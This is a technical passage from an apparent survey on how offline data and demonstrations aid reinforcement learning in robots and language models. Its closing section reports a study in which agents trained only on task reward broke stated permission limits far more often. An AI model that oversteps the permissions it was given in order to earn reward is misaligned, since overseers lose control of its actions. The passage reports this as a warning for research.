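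These figures describe finished policies, so unlike the results for Marvel and FOSP, they don't show how much cost the agent incurred while learning. For driving, Li and colleagues used human recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and trained online in MetaDrive, a simulator that can replay real traffic. They report that GOLD also learned faster and drove better in this setting. Collisions in a simulator do no damage, but how well the policy learns to avoid real ones depends on how realistic the simulated crashes are.

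Chen and colleagues got very different results from a guide. They used Jump-Start RL as a stand-in for GOLD, and in BallCircle it finished with a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 165. This suggests that a guide alone is not enough, but it doesn't refute GOLD, because their version used a Lagrangian algorithm and a smaller offline policy instead of the large transformer.

Later work also disagrees about what the offline stage needs. Li and colleagues chose a transformer because they believed behaviour cloning and common offline algorithms tend to fail on human demonstrations. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) also uses the Waymo recordings and finds cloning fragile, but it reports that conservative offline reinforcement learning produces robust driving policies.

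*RT-Safe* (2026) gives some support to GOLD's premise about the missing collisions. Its developers trained a policy on runs by a scripted expert that avoided collisions, ran the policy for 120 episodes, and added the results, including failures, to the training data. The retrained policy succeeded more often and was safer on 16 tasks from two unseen maps. The developers suspect that the new runs helped because they showed situations the expert rarely got into. The extra data was only 4,807 transitions, but collecting it required letting an imperfect policy fail.

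## What decides whether offline data helps or misleads

The same kind of offline data can help one agent and hold back another. SPiRL lost its advantage when most of its data had random actions, and SUPE worked with missing recordings but not with recordings of clumsy behavior. Average quality explains only part of this, because coverage also matters. A data set can be good enough if it has a few good runs among many bad ones, and a single missing step can make an otherwise excellent data set much less useful.

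### Coverage and the rarest necessary step

The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between how often a good policy $\pi$ visits a state-action pair and how often the data does:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the policy's steps, and $\nu(s,a)$ is its share of the recorded transitions. If a pair makes up 50% of the policy's steps but only 0.5% of the recorded transitions, the ratio is 100. Ten thousand recorded transitions would then include the pair about 50 times, while the same number recorded from the good policy would include it about 5,000 times. $C$ is 1 when the data matches the policy exactly, which is its lowest possible value, and infinite when the data lacks any pair that the policy visits.

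The ten-choice task shows why the worst ratio matters more than the average. Suppose one wrong choice takes the agent off the rewarded route for good. In data from random choices, one run in 1,024 contains the final correct step, so $C$ is 1,024. A demonstrator who is right nine times in ten at every choice lowers $C$ to about 2.9. But if that demonstrator is right only once in a thousand at one of the ten choices, $C$ rises to $1/(0.9^9 \times 0.001)$, or about 2,580. An agent that copies this demonstrator needs about 2,580 episodes on average to reach its first success, about 2.5 times as many as an agent that chooses at random.

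Bad data does much less harm if it only dilutes good data. When half of the transitions come from an expert and half from a random policy, every state-action pair that the expert visits appears at least half as often as in pure expert data. $C$ is therefore at most 2, even though the average run is poor.

A developer can rarely compute $C$, because doing so requires knowing the good policy, which the agent is supposed to find. The coefficient also ignores every pair that the good policy never visits. An expert's own recordings therefore have a perfect score of 1 even if they contain no information about dangers the expert avoids, such as a cliff.

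### What Hy-Q proves under coverage

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, turned coverage into a guarantee for agents that have both recordings and online access. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeats three steps:

1. The agent takes the actions that its critic rates highest and stores the new transitions.
2. It refits the critic to all the recordings and all the online transitions so far, working backwards from the last time step of the task.
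3. It switches to the actions that the new critic rates highest.

Hy-Q uses no pessimism, imitation loss or exploration bonus. The theorem compares the policies $\pi_t$ that it runs in $T$ rounds with any policy $\pi^e$ that the data covers:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi^e} - V^{\pi_t}\right) \le \tilde{O}\left(\max\{C_{\pi^e}, 1\}\, V_{\max}\sqrt{d H^2 T \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}\right)$$

$V$ is a policy's expected return, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ is a measure of the environment's complexity. $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate critics, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound on the total shortfall grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound on the average.

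The coefficient $C_{\pi^e}$ is a less strict measure of coverage than the ratio of frequencies. It compares the critic's average Bellman error on the steps of $\pi^e$ with the typical size of its error on the data. In a task with a single step, a frequency ratio of 100 gives a coefficient of at most 10. The coefficient can be finite when some pairs are missing from the data, provided the critic generalises to them from similar pairs. Poor coverage still matters, because raising $C_{\pi^e}$ from 1 to 10 means the same guarantee requires 100 times as many rounds.

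The proof assumes that the recordings come from the same environment as the online task. It also assumes that the set of candidate critics contains the correct one and is closed under Bellman updates, which nobody can check for a large neural network. The recordings must keep a substantial weight in training as online data accumulates. Song and colleagues do this by using a fixed number of recorded samples per update, which gives some theoretical support to RLPD's half-and-half batch.

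One of their examples shows how online access helps. From the starting state, going left always leads to a reward of 1. Going right leads to a state with two buttons, where one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The recordings contain only runs that went left. A critic that assigns the reward to the wrong button still fits these recordings perfectly. It rates going right as highly as going left, so the agent may go right, press the wrong button and get nothing. Data from one such visit can correct the critic's error.

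The general argument works the same way. Either the critic is accurate in the states its own policy reaches, and the policy does about as well as any policy the data covers, or the agent reaches unfamiliar states and learns from them. This is efficient if pressing the wrong button only loses reward, but the visit counts as progress in the proof even if the button starts a fire.

### Hy-Q with diluted and random data

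The experiments tested whether Hy-Q needs good demonstrations or only good coverage. One task was a simulated combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions per step. One wrong action ruins the run, so random play succeeds with probability $10^{-100}$. In the harder of two data sets, the states came from the best policy, but the recorded actions were random. The best policy's action therefore appears about a tenth of the time in each state, so $C$ is only 10. Behaviour cloning and CQL both failed on this data, but Hy-Q solved the task. It used a fifth to a tenth as many samples, recorded and online combined, as BRIEE, the best online method for this problem.

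The other task was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has few rewards. Hy-Q had 100,000 recorded transitions in three mixtures of expert and random play. The bound on $C$ in the table follows from the mixture.

| Expert share of the data | Bound on $C$ | Hy-Q | DQfD | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | Learned well | Learned well | Competitive |
| 80% | 1.25 | Learned well | Worse than with pure expert data | Competitive |
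| 50% | 2 | Learned well | Failed | Failed |

With each mixture, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth of the online samples that RND, an exploration method designed for such games, used without recordings. However, the expert was also trained with RND, and this comparison doesn't count the samples used to train it.

DQfD probably failed because of its margin loss, which trains the critic to prefer every recorded action, including the random ones. Hy-Q instead learns what happened after each action, so even a recorded mistake gives it accurate information about that action's consequences. Ball and colleagues similarly contrast RLPD, which they describe as agnostic to data quality, with methods that have explicit imitation terms. The limit that Gao and colleagues see in static recordings therefore matters for methods that keep training the agent to prefer recorded actions, but much less for those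 that train a critic on recorded outcomes.

### How many online episodes data can replace

Hy-Q's guarantee gets worse as coverage falls, and with very poor data it can be weaker than the guarantee for learning without offline data. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) asked how few online episodes an agent needs if it uses a given data set as well as possible.

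They measure the combined coverage of the recordings and the best $T$ online episodes the agent could add. Clearly bad policies need little coverage, because a few samples are enough to rule them out. In a task with one decision and separate actions, their condition reduces to roughly

$$n_{\text{on}}(a) \approx \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta}{\max(\Delta_a, \epsilon)^2} - n_{\text{off}}(a)\right)$$

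where $n_{\text{off}}(a)$ and $n_{\text{on}}(a)$ are the recorded and additional online trials of action $a$. $\Delta_a$ is how much worse the action is than the best one, $\epsilon$ is the error the developer accepts, and $\beta$ grows with the size of the problem and the required confidence.

With $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent needs 1,000 trials of the best action, 250 of an action that is 0.2 worse and 40 of one that is 0.5 worse. If the data contains 5,000 trials of the best action and none of the others, the agent can skip its own 1,000 trials of the best action, but the 4,000 extra recordings don't reduce the 290 trials it needs of the other two.

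For the full problem, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano proved that in some environments every algorithm needs at least as many online episodes as this kind of calculation gives. Their algorithm, FTPedel, comes close to that number. It keeps a list of candidate policies, explores only the relevant parts of the environment that the recordings cover poorly, and removes policies it finds to be worse. Even with useless data, it needs barely more online episodes than the best known online method.

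They also constructed an example in which both sources of data are necessary. In one state, the actions are almost equally good, so telling them apart takes many samples, which the recordings provide. In another state, the differences are large, but the recordings show only one of three actions. Without online trials, the policy's shortfall can be on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Without recordings, the agent needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and with both it needs at most about $1/\epsilon^{8/5}$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 episodes without recordings and about 1,600 with them.

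These results apply to environments with a known linear structure, and FTPedel has to enumerate too many policies to be practical for any but the smallest problems. The analysis also doesn't count the runs needed to collect the recordings. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano cite earlier work that does count them. In that setting, combining offline and online data does no better in the worst case than pure online learning or pure logging, whichever needs fewer runs. This matters when a developer has to pay for demonstrations or train an expert to produce them.

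### What a demonstrator's choices reveal

Recordings show which actions a person chose, as well as the rewards and next states. If the person was competent, their choice of an action is a reason to think it is good. In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied how much this evidence helps in bandits, which are problems with one repeated decision and no changing state.

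They describe a demonstrator's competence with two numbers. Knowledgeability, $\lambda$, measures how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs about the rewards are. Deliberateness, $\beta$, measures how consistently the demonstrator acts on those beliefs:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\vartheta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\,\vartheta_b}}$$

where $\vartheta_a$ is the reward that the demonstrator expects from action $a$. With two actions and an expected difference of 1, the demonstrator picks the better one half of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

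Suppose an agent has to find out which of two actions earns a reward of 1 and which earns 0. It sees a perfectly knowledgeable demonstrator with $\beta = 5$ choose the first action, which multiplies the odds in favour of that action by about 148. If the reward is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, seeing a reward of 1 for the same action multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so an agent that learns from the reward but not the choice ignores most of the evidence.

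The agent in the study starts from beliefs that account for both the choices and the rewards in the demonstrations. It then uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of rewards from the current beliefs at each step and takes the action that is best under it. In the theory, the gain depends on which actions appear in the demonstrations. A competent demonstrator uses only a few actions, which are likely to include the best one. If the agent has to search among 20 actions for 1,000 steps, the standard bound on its regret is proportional to $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 20 \times \log 20}$, about 245. If the demonstrations reliably narrow the search to two actions, the figure falls to about 37.

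Hao and colleagues then varied the demonstrator's competence in simulations with only ten demonstrations and 1,000 online steps, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agent that ignored the demonstrator's choices did only slightly better than an agent with no demonstrations, however good the demonstrator was. The agent that accounted for competence had much lower regret. Its advantage grew with the demonstrator's deliberateness and shrank as the demonstrator's knowledge got worse. It still outperformed the other two when its assumptions about competence were moderately wrong.

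In practice, the agent has to estimate competence from the data. It can estimate deliberateness from how consistent the demonstrator's choices are, but Hao and colleagues explain that it cannot reliably estimate knowledgeability from one demonstrator in one environment. A consistent demonstrator with a false belief can therefore look like an expert. If every recorded driver wrongly believes a bend is safe at high speed, their consistency will make the agent more confident in the mistake.

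*Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) extends this idea to tasks with changing states. It compares two agents given the same demonstrations on RiverSwim-25, a chain of states in which the agent must move against a current to reach the large reward. Regret was about 33,500 for the agent that treated demonstrations as ordinary transitions and 108 for the agent that modelled the demonstrator's competence. The first agent also benefited less as the demonstrators improved, probably because better demonstrators try fewer actions, so their recordings contain less information about the alternatives.

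Before using a data set, a developer may want to know whether competent agents produced it. *Expert or not?* (2025) proposes a score that measures how much the recorded behaviour differs from random behaviour, taking into account the actions' estimated value. On simulated locomotion tasks, the score correlated strongly with how well several offline algorithms performed, and computing it did not require training an agent. The score can help a developer choose an algorithm, but it does not test whether the data covers rare dangers.

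### Rainbow-DemoRL compares the strategies

The theoretical work suggests that direct reuse of recordings should be valuable, but it doesn't compare all the practical alternatives. Bhatt and colleagues did this in March 2026 with three strategies and their combinations:

- Strategy A uses the recordings during online training, either in half of every batch, as RLPD does, or through an imitation loss.
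- Strategy B starts online training from a pre-trained policy, with or without a pre-trained critic.
- Strategy C keeps the offline policy fixed and mixes its actions with the online policy's, using IBRL, CHEQ or a residual policy.

The tests covered five robot-task settings. Two simulated arms, a Panda and an xArm6, each had one task of picking up a cube and another of pushing it, and the Panda also stacked cubes. Each method trained three times per setting. Its score was the area under the curve of success rate over training, which reflects both learning speed and final success. This score was compared with that of soft actor-critic without recordings.

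| Strategy | Best or typical version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recordings in half of every batch | Faster than any version of B |
| B | CQL pre-training, closely followed by a cloned policy with an untrained critic | Faster than no recordings |
| C | Residual policy | Faster than no recordings, but results for C varied widely |
| A and B | Recordings in every batch and a cloned policy with an untrained critic | Fastest overall |
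| A and C | Recordings in every batch and IBRL | Much faster than no recordings |
| B and C | Several similar combinations | Moderate gain |
| A, B and C | Often recordings in every batch and IBRL | Faster than no recordings, but behind the best mix of A and B |

The best combination, also one of the simplest, is to clone a policy, start with an untrained critic and keep sampling the demonstrations. More complex offline pre-training often slowed the agent down because the critic had to unlearn its conservative ratings. CQL did well by itself, but in matched comparisons across combinations, cloning was the only form of pre-training that consistently helped. Sampling the demonstrations helped in every setting.

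The advice is less clear for difficult tasks. As tasks got harder, sampling the recordings helped less, while the imitation loss and two forms of conservative pre-training helped more. Bhatt and colleagues left out cube stacking with the xArm6 because the agent without recordings failed to learn it within a million steps. Leaving it out makes sense for a percentage comparison with that agent, but it removes the task where recordings might have mattered most.

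The comparison of strategies A and B isn't quite fair either. The agents that sampled recordings made five updates per environment step and had five critics, while the others made one update per step and had two critics. Some of the gain attributed to the recordings may therefore come from the additional training.

The rewards were dense, and the agents used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward 20 steps away counted for only about 1% of its value. A pre-trained critic is most useful for carrying the value of a distant reward back to earlier steps, so it could do little to help on these tasks. The nearly expert demonstrations came from an agent trained for more than a million steps, and the team kept only runs that reached at least 90% of the agent's peak return. Cloning works well on such data, which contains little bad behaviour for a more complex method to filter out.

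The final score rescales the results so that the best method in each setting gets 1, which means a 5% lead in one setting can count as much as a 50% lead in another. The study is good evidence about what to try first on a short task with a good demonstrator. It did not measure safety, so it doesn't show which strategy causes the fewest accidents.

### Whether to keep the policy or the data

The recommendation to keep sampling the recordings seems to conflict with WSRL, which discards them and often learned faster than RLPD. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain this in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* by proposing that the agent should preserve whichever is better, the pre-trained policy or the data.

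One way to decide how to use offline data is to compare the pretrained policy's average return with that of the recorded runs. If the policy is clearly better, online training should stay close to it, for example with a WSRL warm-up. If the recordings are clearly better, the agent should keep sampling them and may even discard the policy, as RLPD does. If the two are about equal, the choice between these approaches should matter little.

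The rule correctly predicted the outcome in 45 of 63 settings, which paired each of 21 data sets from walking, maze, robot-hand and kitchen tasks with each of three pre-training methods. Each setting was run with ten random seeds.

| Measured outcome | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| Little difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
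| Keeping the data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule predicts better than always choosing to keep the policy, which would have been right in only 27 settings. It is least accurate when the policy and the data are about equal, where it was right in two of eight settings. In theory, a wrong prediction matters least in these cases, but keeping the data was better in four of the eight.

The rule also explains part of the Rainbow-DemoRL result. A policy cloned from nearly perfect runs is unlikely to outperform them by much, which is a good reason to keep the runs. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled test of offline training. The test varied the noise in the data and the complexity of the best policy, with 50,000 transitions per data set. When both were low to moderate, behaviour cloning and IQL only matched the policy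 that had produced the data.

But average return is a crude measure of coverage. A data set with one perfect run and nine failures has a low average, even though the perfect run may contain everything the agent needs. Measuring the pre-trained policy's return also usually requires running it, which carries little risk in a simulator but may cause an accident on a real robot.

### When a prior is worse than none

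The harmful priors in earlier experiments include cautious offline policies with a mismatched multiplier, overconfident reference distributions, and PARROT's skills, which were learned only from safe successes. In all three cases, training gave the agent strong preferences where the data provided little support for them. More data of the same kind might not have helped, but SSkP probably did need more, since it got worse as its data shrank.

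In all three cases, training gave the agent strong preferences in places where the data barely supported them. More recordings of the same kind might not have helped. SSkP, however, performed worse with less data, so it probably did need more.

Recordings can also mislead an agent if the environment has changed. The proofs for Hy-Q and FTPedel assume the same dynamics offline and online, and the 63 settings above share this restriction. Suppose a robot once earned 10 points with a fast turn, but its tyres have worn and the turn now earns nothing. A slow turn earns 4. If the fast turn is equally common in the recorded and online halves of each batch, the critic minimizes its squared error by rating that turn 5. The agent keeps choosing the fast turn, and further experience doesn't correct the rating because half the evidence is always out of date.

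An agent that stops using its recordings after pre-training can eventually correct this error. Giving the critic information about the tyres would also help, because it could then tell the two situations apart. The effect of changed dynamics depends on how the agent uses the old data. SOOPER, which keeps updating its dynamics model online, worked despite moderate mismatches, whereas Ayabe and colleagues first removed the constraint that kept the agent close to the recorded actions.

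### Why clean logs are weak evidence of safety

A developer may have a large data set with no violations at all and conclude that the recorded behaviour is safe. The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate if the steps are independent and have the same risk $p$. The chance of seeing no violation in 10,000 steps is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

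$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The log is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 0.03% per step. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 steps is $1 - (1-p)^{1{,}000}$, or about 26%. To bring the upper estimate of this chance down to 1%, the developer would need about 300,000 steps without a violation.

In practice, steps are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 steps come from ten mornings, and the danger depends on whether the floor is wet that morning. The developer then has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the chance of a dangerous morning is 26%. Over ten new mornings, the chance of at least one being dangerous could be as high as 95%, even if the robot takes only 100 steps each morning.

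The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the log, and online training changes that policy. Suppose the recorded robot moved fast in 0.1% of its steps. The log contains only ten fast movements, all harmless, so the upper bound on the risk of a single fast movement is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, again about 26%. If the agent learns to move fast in 5% of its steps, the log is consistent with a risk as high as about 1.3% per step from fast movements alone. That is more than 40 times the original bound and would make a violation within 1,000 steps almost certain.

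If the log contains no fast movements, the developer can't use it to bound their risk without further assumptions. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano proved a similar result for reward. In their example, an agent has plenty of data on the best action and none on the others. A pessimistic algorithm will correctly choose the recorded action, but it can't confirm this choice without trying each alternative many times. The developer wants to avoid those trials when an alternative might break the robot.

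More generally, if the risk depends only on the state and action, a new policy's violation rate can be up to $C$ times the recorded policy's rate, where the coverage coefficient $C$ now compares the new policy with the data. At $C = 100$, the original bound of 0.03% per step becomes 3%. An agent tends to raise $C$ as it learns, because it moves towards actions that its critic overrates, and these are often missing from the data. The 10,000 clean steps therefore become weaker evidence as updates move the policy further from the one that recorded them.

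## Demonstrations before reinforcement learning in language models

Developers of large language models also tend to train on demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) cites an early example in which Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, then trained it further with rewards based on human feedback. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is behaviour cloning applied to text. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

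### How text fits the framework

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A trajectory is a complete answer, and the reward often comes only at the end. The SFT model serves as a prior for reinforcement learning, which starts from its weights. Many methods also add a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model, much as SPiRL does with its skill prior.

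A closed task, such as a maths problem, is easier to train on than a robot task. The next state is the old text plus one token, so there are no dynamics to learn, and the developer can restart from the same prompt as often as necessary. A wrong answer wastes some computation but usually harms no one, so safety violations during training, the main worry with a robot, hardly matter. Safety depends mostly on how the finished model behaves.

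That changes once the model can use tools. An agent with access to a real server can delete files or send emails that can't be recalled while it is learning. A developer can confine the agent to a simulated system, but then the confinement provides the protection, not the demonstrations. HIL-SERL's robots similarly relied on a low-level controller and a human operator for safety.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without initial demonstrations

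Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same base model. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while R1 started with demonstrations. Both used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

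$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. GRPO trains no critic, so it avoids the errors critics make in overrating or underrating actions, which cause serious problems in robot learning. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

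R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers per step, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1's training was meant to fix this and had four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
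2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. A second round of SFT on the best of the model's own new answers mixed with other data, about 800,000 examples in total according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark score | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
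|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero is better compared with R1 after stage 2 than with the final R1, which went through too many stages to show what the initial demonstrations did. After stage 2, each model had had one stage of reinforcement learning. The model with demonstrations scored 25 points higher on following instructions but 4 points lower on AIME and 14 points lower on CNMO. Some of that loss may be due to the language reward, which Guo and colleagues found slightly reduced performance. They also argue that SFT can hold back exploration because answers written by people often leave out checking and reconsidering.

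R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a significant amount of reasoning, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Its pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong base model can do without a separate demonstration stage, not that it can do without demonstrations altogether.

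The KL penalty also did little to keep the models close to their starting points. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so R1-Zero had 26 reference models in succession. A penalty whose reference is regularly replaced slows a model's drift from its starting behaviour but does not limit how far it can eventually drift.

### LUFFY puts recorded answers into the update

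A weaker model may fail every attempt at a hard question, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LUFFY, which uses a group of eight answers for each question. The model writes seven, and the eighth is a correct answer that DeepSeek-R1 wrote earlier.

LUFFY computes each advantage as the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's own answers are wrong, the average is $1/8$, so the recorded answer gets an advantage of 0.875. If six of the seven are right, the average is $7/8$ and the recorded answer's advantage falls to 0.125. If all seven are right, its advantage is zero. The demonstration's influence on each question therefore shrinks as the model learns to answer it, so the developer doesn't have to choose a schedule for lowering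 an imitation weight.

In a first version, the model mostly reinforced recorded tokens that it already considered likely. The size of the push on a recorded token with probability $p$ was proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. The unlikely tokens may be the ones that contain the new reasoning, so LUFFY passes the probability through a shaping function:

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

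The push is then proportional to $f'(p)\,p(1-p)$, which is about 0.07 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.01$. Without this change, LUFFY learned quickly at first but soon stopped exploring and ended up performing no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on about 45,000 questions with recorded answers. The model averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with LUFFY, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, on a harder set of questions, the training reward collapsed to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY.

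The comparison with SFT didn't hold up. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the SFT baselines. When the software split a large batch into parts, the more serious bug made it use the gradients from only the first part. LUFFY ran on different software without that bug, although Limozin and colleagues had to fix the smaller one in LUFFY's reinforcement learning code when they reproduced it. With the bugs fixed, SFT alone scored 52.2, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0. A shortened version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning still scored 55.6 and used about 55% of LUFFY's computation.

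On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected two-stage method averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, while LUFFY averaged 14.4. After SFT, reinforcement learning began with a reward of about 60%, so groups often contained both right and wrong answers from the start. LUFFY probably did worse because its reward began near zero, and one recorded answer in eight was not enough to teach the model mathematics while it was also learning from its own attempts.

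This is strong evidence against using LUFFY to replace SFT, at least for mathematics on these two models. It isn't evidence against using recorded answers during reinforcement learning, because none of the published work applied such a method after a properly trained SFT stage, as Limozin and colleagues point out. In Bhatt and colleagues' robot tests, the best strategy was to clone the demonstrations and then keep sampling them, so it seems worth trying SFT followed by reinforcement learning that still uses recorded answers.

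### Demonstrating habits instead of answers

If SFT is worth doing, we need to know what the examples should contain. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain why two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by different amounts when trained in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama only 30%.

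Even before this training, Qwen's answers more often contained four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen combinations of them. They fine-tuned Llama on these before reinforcement learning:

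| Examples used for SFT | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All four habits, or backtracking with or without one other | Large improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
| All four habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30–35%, as without SFT |

Longer answers give a model more computation to work with, but the placeholder control showed that length alone did not help. The demonstrations didn't need correct answers either, since reinforcement learning can teach correctness by rewarding right answers. But it can only strengthen a habit that appears in some successful answers, so demonstrating the habits provides a kind of coverage that the base model lacks. After SFT on all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two.

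These examples came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages rich in the four habits. It then improved about as much as Qwen on Countdown, while a version trained on pages with few of them improved little. The result comes from one game and small models, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, took the idea of wrong demonstrations further. They inserted realistic errors into solutions to school-level word problems, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the later steps. With 361 versions of the data, they fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters and then applied GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every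 example was corrupted. Afterwards it was about 60% in both cases. (These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is correct.)

The examples could also be very short. Eight three-line additions with wrong sums, used only to show the layout of an answer, led to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% without SFT. But eight additions with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and it's hard to see why wrong sums should be better, so some of these differences are probably chance. The advantage of short layout examples is better supported, because nearly every other set, from 8 to 256 examples, beat all 361 versions of the full data.

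This seems to contradict the failure of empty reasoning in Countdown, but the tasks probably explain the difference. Countdown requires searching through many combinations, so a model that never backtracks gets stuck, whereas a school word problem mostly needs a few steps in the right order. The quality of the reward may matter too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama needed SFT on explicit reasoning, not just final answers, to learn much from reinforcement learning when training questions were scarce or rewards were noisy.

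### When more supervised training makes things worse

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a model with four billion parameters on the same mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained for 32 passes scored slightly higher on a mathematics benchmark, at 15.8% compared with 15.2%. But it was far more certain of each next token, with an average entropy of 0.024 instead of 0.184, and it gained much less from reinforcement learning.

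Overconfidence hurts because GRPO learns by comparing different answers. If a model takes a better approach with probability 0.1, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including it. If longer SFT cuts that probability to 0.001, the chance falls to 1.6%. Liu and colleagues also found that the overtrained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning but that its weights moved less. They averaged the overtrained model's weights with those of the base model and reset the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions. This restored much of the benefit of reinforcement learning on mathematics and agent tasks.

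A developer can't detect this problem from scores after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating a small set of examples many times can raise those scores, but that high scores do not reliably predict gains from later reinforcement learning. In their tests, Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Trying short runs of reinforcement learning from several stages of SFT is safer, but it takes more compute.

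### Whether demonstrated caution survives

Reinforcement learning removed the wrong arithmetic because the reward depended on the answer. A reward that ignores a demonstrated behaviour, such as asking for permission, gives the model no incentive to keep it, and training may remove the behaviour if skipping it earns more reward.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested agents on constructed tasks whose instructions state what the agent may use, comparing cases with the same task and score but different permissions. Under restricted permission, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. The rate was 25.0% after reinforcement learning on task reward alone and 91.7% when the reward also included a penalty for violations. The agent trained with the penalty still used extra resources when the instructions allowed them.

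These percentages combine safety with task completion, so they are not violation rates. The test also shows what happened to the model's existing caution, whether or not that caution came from demonstrations. The result is still a clear warning, because the agents received the rules and the tasks could be completed without breaking them.

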